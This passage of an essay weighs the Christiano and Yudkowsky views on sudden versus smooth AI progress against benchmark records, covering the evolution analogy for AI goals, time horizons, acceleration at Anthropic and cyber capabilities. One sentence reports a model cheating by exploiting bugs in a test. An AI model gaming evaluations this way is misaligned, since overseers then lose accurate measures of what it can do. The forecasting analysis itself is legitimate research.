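Yudkowsky and Soares think this affects what kind of mind results. Natural selection was under strong pressure to find compact tricks. Looking like a good friend helped our ancestors in their groups, and the simplest way to produce that appearance was to make people who really were good friends, because the genome had no room for a complete guide to faking it. A neural network has room for enormous numbers of separate patterns. They guess that the models of 2024 were vast collections of fairly shallow patterns, partly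 because Llama 3.1 performs at most about 500 steps in sequence to produce each piece of a word. They add that the models of August 2025 already seemed less shallow.

Their account weakens Yudkowsky's own argument that some small change to an ape-like brain must have brought many abilities at once. That may be true of evolution, which could make only small, compact changes. Gradient descent can build abilities one at a time, as thousands of separate patterns, so it need not find the same compact change or produce all the abilities together. It might still do so if compact solutions turn out to work better. Yudkowsky and Soares also warn against loose biological comparisons, such as calling an early chatbot a mind at the lizard stage.

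### A separate argument about goals

Evolution also appears in a different argument, about what an AI will want. Natural selection favoured fitness, yet people don't try to have as many descendants as possible. They want food, sex, friendship and children, which usually led to descendants in the past, but they also use contraception. So training an AI toward a goal may produce one that wants something else.

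This argument depends only on the premises that selection favoured fitness, which is true by definition, and that the resulting creatures want things other than fitness. Both premises would hold whether hominins had been under steady selection for intelligence for millions of years or intelligence had been purely a by-product.

Critics also dispute the analogy between evolution and AI training. Pope argues that people in the Stone Age and people today are separate brains that learned from different experiences, not one trained system in two environments, so the change in behaviour is little evidence of how a trained AI will act in new surroundings. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that a genome has no way to specify an abstract goal that every adult will hold, whereas training shapes the finished network directly, so evolution's failure to instil such a goal is weak evidence that developers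 will fail. The same post accepts the weaker claim that selecting for something need not produce a mind that wants it.

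## Has AI progress been smooth where it was aimed and sudden where it was not?

If apes leapt ahead because selection had neglected the abilities that mattered, AI should improve steadily at the abilities developers work hardest on, and any leaps should come in abilities that developers neglected or that arose as by-products. Outside evaluators have tested models dating back to 2019 in enough detail for a first check of this prediction.

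### What would count against each view

| Kind of ability | What Christiano expects | What Yudkowsky expects |
|---|---|---|
| Developers have long competed to improve it | Steady gains, which may speed up | Possible leaps, when a missing piece falls into place |
| Developers neglected it or got it as a by-product | Possible leaps | Possible leaps |

Both men allow that neglected abilities can improve suddenly, so even a large leap in one is little evidence for one view over the other. A large jump would be evidence against Christiano if several well-funded developers had been trying to improve that ability for years and their spending on it had not jumped to match.

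Evidence against Yudkowsky's view is harder to get, because he doesn't say where the next threshold lies. A smooth record only makes his view gradually less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Christiano's view gives a 95% chance of no such jump by the end of 2026 and Yudkowsky's gives 70%. Seeing no jump by then would favour Christiano's view by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4 to 1. Someone who started at even odds would then give it a 58% chance of being right.

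The answer also depends on what "aimed" means. Developers can want an ability for years before they find a way to train it, because training optimizes a proxy for what they want. Christiano's argument requires the broad sense, in which developers want the ability and compete to provide it. If "aimed" covers only what a training run rewards, his prediction is easier to defend but less useful for forecasting, because nobody knows which abilities developers will learn to train next.

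### How steady progress can look sudden

On FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI, the best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI (September 2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* That looks like a leap, but percentages change fastest in the middle of the scale. A standard model of tests gives the chance of a right answer as

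p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

where θ is the ability of the test-taker and b is the difficulty of the question. Turned round, this makes θ − b equal to ln(p/(1 − p)). For the two FrontierMath scores that is −2.9 and 3.7. If ability had risen evenly over the 14 months in between, the scores would have been:

| Months after launch | θ − b | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.9 | 5% |
| 3.5 | −1.3 | 22% |
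| 7 | 0.4 | 59% |
| 10.5 | 2.0 | 89% |
| 14 | 3.7 | 98% |

The score gains 37 points in the second period and 9 in the last, although ability rises by the same amount in each. The two real scores are therefore consistent with either a steady rise or a leap. The table is only a rough guide because it treats all the questions as equally hard, and Epoch AI has revised the questions since the launch.

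The test set-up can matter as much as the scale. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into an unfamiliar game without instructions. The Decoder gives the best score in late July 2026 as 30.2%. GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% under the standard rules and 99.9% in a set-up that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The gain over the July score was therefore 32.5 or 69.7 points, depending on the set-up.

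A combined trend can also accelerate when none of the individual trends does. Benjamin Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year throughout, and Anthropic about tenfold. If one firm earns 9 and triples every year while another earns 1 and grows tenfold, their total goes from 10 to 37, 181 and 1,243. The total grows 3.7-fold, then 4.9-fold, then 6.9-fold, though each firm's growth rate stays the same.

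Finally, an ability may improve faster because developers are spending more on it. That would reveal nothing about thresholds in the ability itself.

### Abilities that developers aimed at

The longest series on software work comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It introduced its measure, the "time horizon", in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on each task, then fits a curve for each model that relates its success rate to the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

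| Model | Released | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | by September 2026 | about a working week |

The first five figures come from a January 2026 update in which METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks. The Opus 4.6 figure comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the last comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information.

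The horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days counting only from 2023 and every 89 days counting only from 2024. These rates also depend on the choice of tasks, as the older task set gave 165 days instead of 131 for the period since 2023.

Whether GPT-6 Astra looks like a leap depends on the baseline. If the time horizon had doubled every 196 days from Opus 4.5 onward, it would have reached about 16 hours by September 2026. If Astra's horizon of one working week means 40 hours, it was nearly nine months ahead of that trend. Doubling every 89 days would have given 57 hours, which puts Astra about six weeks behind.

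The latest estimates are also the least certain. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and METR has since added longer ones. METR (2026) also found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated by exploiting bugs in the test.

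Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes of pace more systematically, fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures and checking how well each curve predicted later data. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: METR's horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the older models.

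The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused on training for these conditions, and progress on the benchmark followed a single straight line. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in slope.

This appears to be the reverse of what Christiano predicts, because the abilities developers cared about most jumped while the neglected one rose smoothly. His defenders can answer that developers only began to train reasoning directly in 2024, so the pressure on it changed, as he thinks it did for hominins. That answer uses the narrow sense of "aimed", since developers had wanted better mathematics and code for years and then found a much better way of getting them within a few months. Ngo worried about this kind of late discovery. The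 jump was probably modest, however, since METR described its horizons as following a smooth trend up to March 2025, several months after the first reasoning models appeared.

### Has progress doubled its speed?

From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic with access to internal data and unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

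METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the change. However, CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and that it falls to 1.4 when models from every developer are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*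 (2026) reports that METR also acknowledges that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If it was, part of the doubling is a return to normal.

People also disagree about the shape of the curve. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone who looks only at public models can see one step up at Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, and no other change of pace. Adding the unreleased models rules out that pattern. But *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that a step at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well. Mowshowitz's reading is a smooth acceleration, while dprkay's includes a jump in general ability, which is what developers aim at.

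### Is that a discontinuity?

AI Impacts measures jumps in years of progress at the old rate. On that scale, a year at 1.9 times the old rate puts Anthropic 0.9 years ahead of its former trend, and the top of METR's interval puts it 1.8 years ahead. Both are far smaller than the rare jumps of more than ten years, and Anthropic moved ahead of its trend over several models. By this definition there has been no large discontinuity.

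But the definition is very hard to satisfy in a field that moves this fast. If horizons double every four months, a ten-year jump would be 30 doublings, or a factor of about a billion, which would take a model from five-hour tasks to tasks of more than 500,000 years. A one-year jump would multiply the horizon by eight. That would matter a great deal to anyone relying on the old trend, but it would fall far short of the ten years AI Impacts requires. METR's series also covers only seven years, so there is no ten-year trend to compare a jump with. The absence of a large discontinuity therefore supports Christiano less than it seems to.

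### Hacking as a by-product

Computer security is the clearest case of an ability that developers say they did not aim at. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because of its skill at attacking software, giving it to selected organisations so that they could fix their own weaknesses first. In its announcement, Anthropic said that it had not explicitly trained these skills and that they had emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

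Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 at exploiting known flaws, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The model's advantage at finding flaws was less clear. Twenty-one large organisations reported 142% more serious flaws in April 2026 than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million of free usage for the effort, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

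A seven-month jump is real but small, and neglect of hacking may not explain it. If Mythos was also a step up in general ability, as dprkay's version of the graph suggests, then its hacking improved because its general ability did. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* (thezvi) that the model fits the trend after accounting for its greater size, and that the trend break was Anthropic's renewed ability to train larger models.

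Some of the suddenness also comes from how separate skills combine. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on isolated puzzles and on simulated attacks with many steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes continued improvement on the puzzles and significant improvement on the long attacks. If a model must get all ten steps of an attack right, raising its success rate on each step from 80% to 95% raises its chance of finishing from 11% to 60%. Steady gains in each skill can therefore produce a sudden gain on tasks that combine them, whether or not anyone was aiming at those tasks.

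Better evidence that hacking can be a by-product comes from the Chinese company Moonshot, which removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse. The Next Web (October 2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, while its predecessor had scored 33%. So 48 of the 57.5 points gained over the predecessor, or 83%, remained. On the scale of ln(p/(1 − p)), which corrects for scores crowding together near 100%, about 73% of the gain remained.

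Most of Kimi's gain therefore came from something other than training in cyberattacks, presumably general skill with software. This resembles Yudkowsky's picture, in which brains selected for chipping hand axes could also build nuclear power plants. But with only one score from each of two models, we can't tell whether the skill jumped or rose in step with coding ability, and a skill that depends this closely on coding was hardly neglected.

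### Abilities that developers want but cannot easily train

Judgment is a better example of neglect, since developers want it badly but have no automatic way to score it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones.

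METR tested this in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, while their time horizons on checkable tasks kept growing exponentially.

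Everyday research work falls in between. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that from March to October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. So in October, agents inside OpenAI succeeded half the time only on tasks of two to four hours or less, compared with tasks of about a working week on METR's tests. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that forecasts built on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. The two figures measure different things, because METR's tasks come with full instructions and a clear measure of success, while an employee's work depends on unstated knowledge. Christiano's argument is about usefulness, which is closer to what OpenAI measured.

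### Two readings of the same record

A supporter of Christiano can point out that every surprise so far amounts to months of progress, not years. Agents became more useful at OpenAI while people kept doing the parts that agents did badly, so the agents' value did not jump when they gained a single missing skill. Even the speed-up at Anthropic fits his view, because he expects AI to take over research gradually. He is still worried, though. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board and was speaking personally, sees a reasonable chance of a catastrophe within six months.

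A supporter of Yudkowsky can point to the reasoning models. Developers had wanted better reasoning all along, and when they found a way to train it, progress jumped and then continued at two to three times its earlier rate. The models also got better at hacking without being specifically trained for it. The same could happen with judgment, and the jump might be larger, because judgment is what AI still needs in order to do research without people.

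The size of the jumps in AI ability fits Christiano's view better, but the record does not show the contrast he predicted between abilities developers aimed at and those they neglected. The only clear change of pace came in abilities they aimed at. Hacking rose with general ability, and judgment has lagged without any sudden jump. No one has measured judgment for long enough to establish a trend, so a future jump in it would be hard to recognise. Christiano's own test, based on doublings of world output, cannot decide the matter yet because output is still growing at a few percent a year, and neither the four-year nor the one-year doubling has begun.
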